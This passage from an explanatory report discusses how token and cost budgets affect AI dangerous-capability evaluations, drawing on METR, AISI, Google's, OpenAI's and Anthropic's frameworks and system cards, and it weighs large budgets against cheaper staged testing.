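METR also notes that agents may work differently when they know their budget. Someone with a week for a job plans it differently from someone with a day. An agent may therefore make less progress in the first 2 million tokens of a long run than it would if it knew it had only 2 million. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how evaluators will score them.

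Projections this uncertain are more useful for raising concerns than for dismissing them. If a developer considers a 40 percent success rate dangerous, a projection of 48 percent at 500 million tokens is a good reason to do some runs at that budget. A projection of 30 percent would be weak evidence that the model is safe, particularly if nobody has tested it beyond 50 million tokens.

### What the companies commit to

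In its current framework, Google writes that it seeks to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" when it tests for dangerous capabilities, so that the tests cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. The appropriate amount of compute depends on the threat, and Google gives no figure in that passage.

Google also sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Larger token budgets, like better models, can use up the safety margin between the alert threshold and that level. At the slope of 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a 10-point margin disappears if users run the model with 3.6 times as many tokens as the evaluators did.

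Under Google's framework, tests have to be conservative because other people may try much harder than Google does to bring out a model's abilities. AI research is an exception, because Google doesn't expect others to put much more effort into it than Google does. It may therefore also judge this capability by how much AI speeds up its own research, which provides evidence from heavy use without a separate test. This approach wouldn't work for weapons or hacking, because Google doesn't carry out attacks.

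OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy. It expected this inability argument to stop working soon. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, OpenAI treats any single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound. That is the right way to read a test that stops early. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but to show that it hasn't, OpenAI also needs to estimate how much more the model could do with better tools or a larger budget.

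In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for hacking. *Path to Astra* describes this level as the ability, "with the right tools and access", to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The description mentions no budget. This makes little difference for Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network at a median cost of $429, but it would matter for a model that needed $1 million to do the same.

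OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI law and depends on legal thresholds for training compute. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on these thresholds. OpenAI can therefore use the Preparedness Framework to respond to a capability that appears only with more inference compute.

Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It was referring to tests of whether the model behaves well, but by the same reasoning, a model that fails a dangerous task at one budget may succeed at another.

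In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could use the revision to adopt its own researcher's proposal.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes AI research tasks whose pass marks, as METR describes them, are the scores a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Passing shows how much human work the model can match, but not how much compute it needs. One agent might reach the 40-hour mark for $20 and another for $20,000, and both would pass.

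In March, AISI found that some organisations reported the limits they placed on their tests, but that the practice wasn't yet consistent. It asked them to publish token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits, so that readers could tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early.

### Reasons to keep some budgets small

Tests with very large budgets can overstate how dangerous a model is in ordinary use. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 a run. Many users probably spend about that much on a task. If a model is dangerous only when someone spends $10 million on one task, restricting it for everyone would take a lot away from ordinary users and prevent little harm. The developer could instead watch for customers with very large budgets, though this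 wouldn't work for an open model.

A state with $10 million could instead employ 50 experts for a year at $200,000 each. If a model needs $10 million of compute to do what those experts could do, it adds less to the danger than its success rate suggests. METR's review includes measures that compare agents with people at equal cost. These measures leave out some advantages of AI, such as speed and not having to recruit people who could leak the plan.

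Fixed budgets also make models easier to compare. Evaluators may even set a tight cap deliberately, because the best models may all score close to 100 percent under a generous one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range. A capability curve lets readers compare scores at any budget that both tests cover.

Evaluators can use fewer tokens by saving the largest budgets for the tasks that need them. Suppose they plan five runs on each of 100 tasks. With 500 million tokens per run, the full test could use 250 billion tokens. They could instead start with 2 million tokens per run on every task, allow 50 million on the 40 tasks that the model hasn't solved, and then allow 500 million on the five most dangerous tasks that are still unsolved. This would use at most 23.5 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many. AISI also reserves its very large budgets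 for the hardest tasks.

Evaluators can also reduce the number of runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it avoided 57 to 97 percent of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The reduction may be smaller for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators usually plan few runs of such expensive tests. The program also requires more data when a model appears to succeed less than 1 percent of the time, since the test may be meant to find such rare successes.
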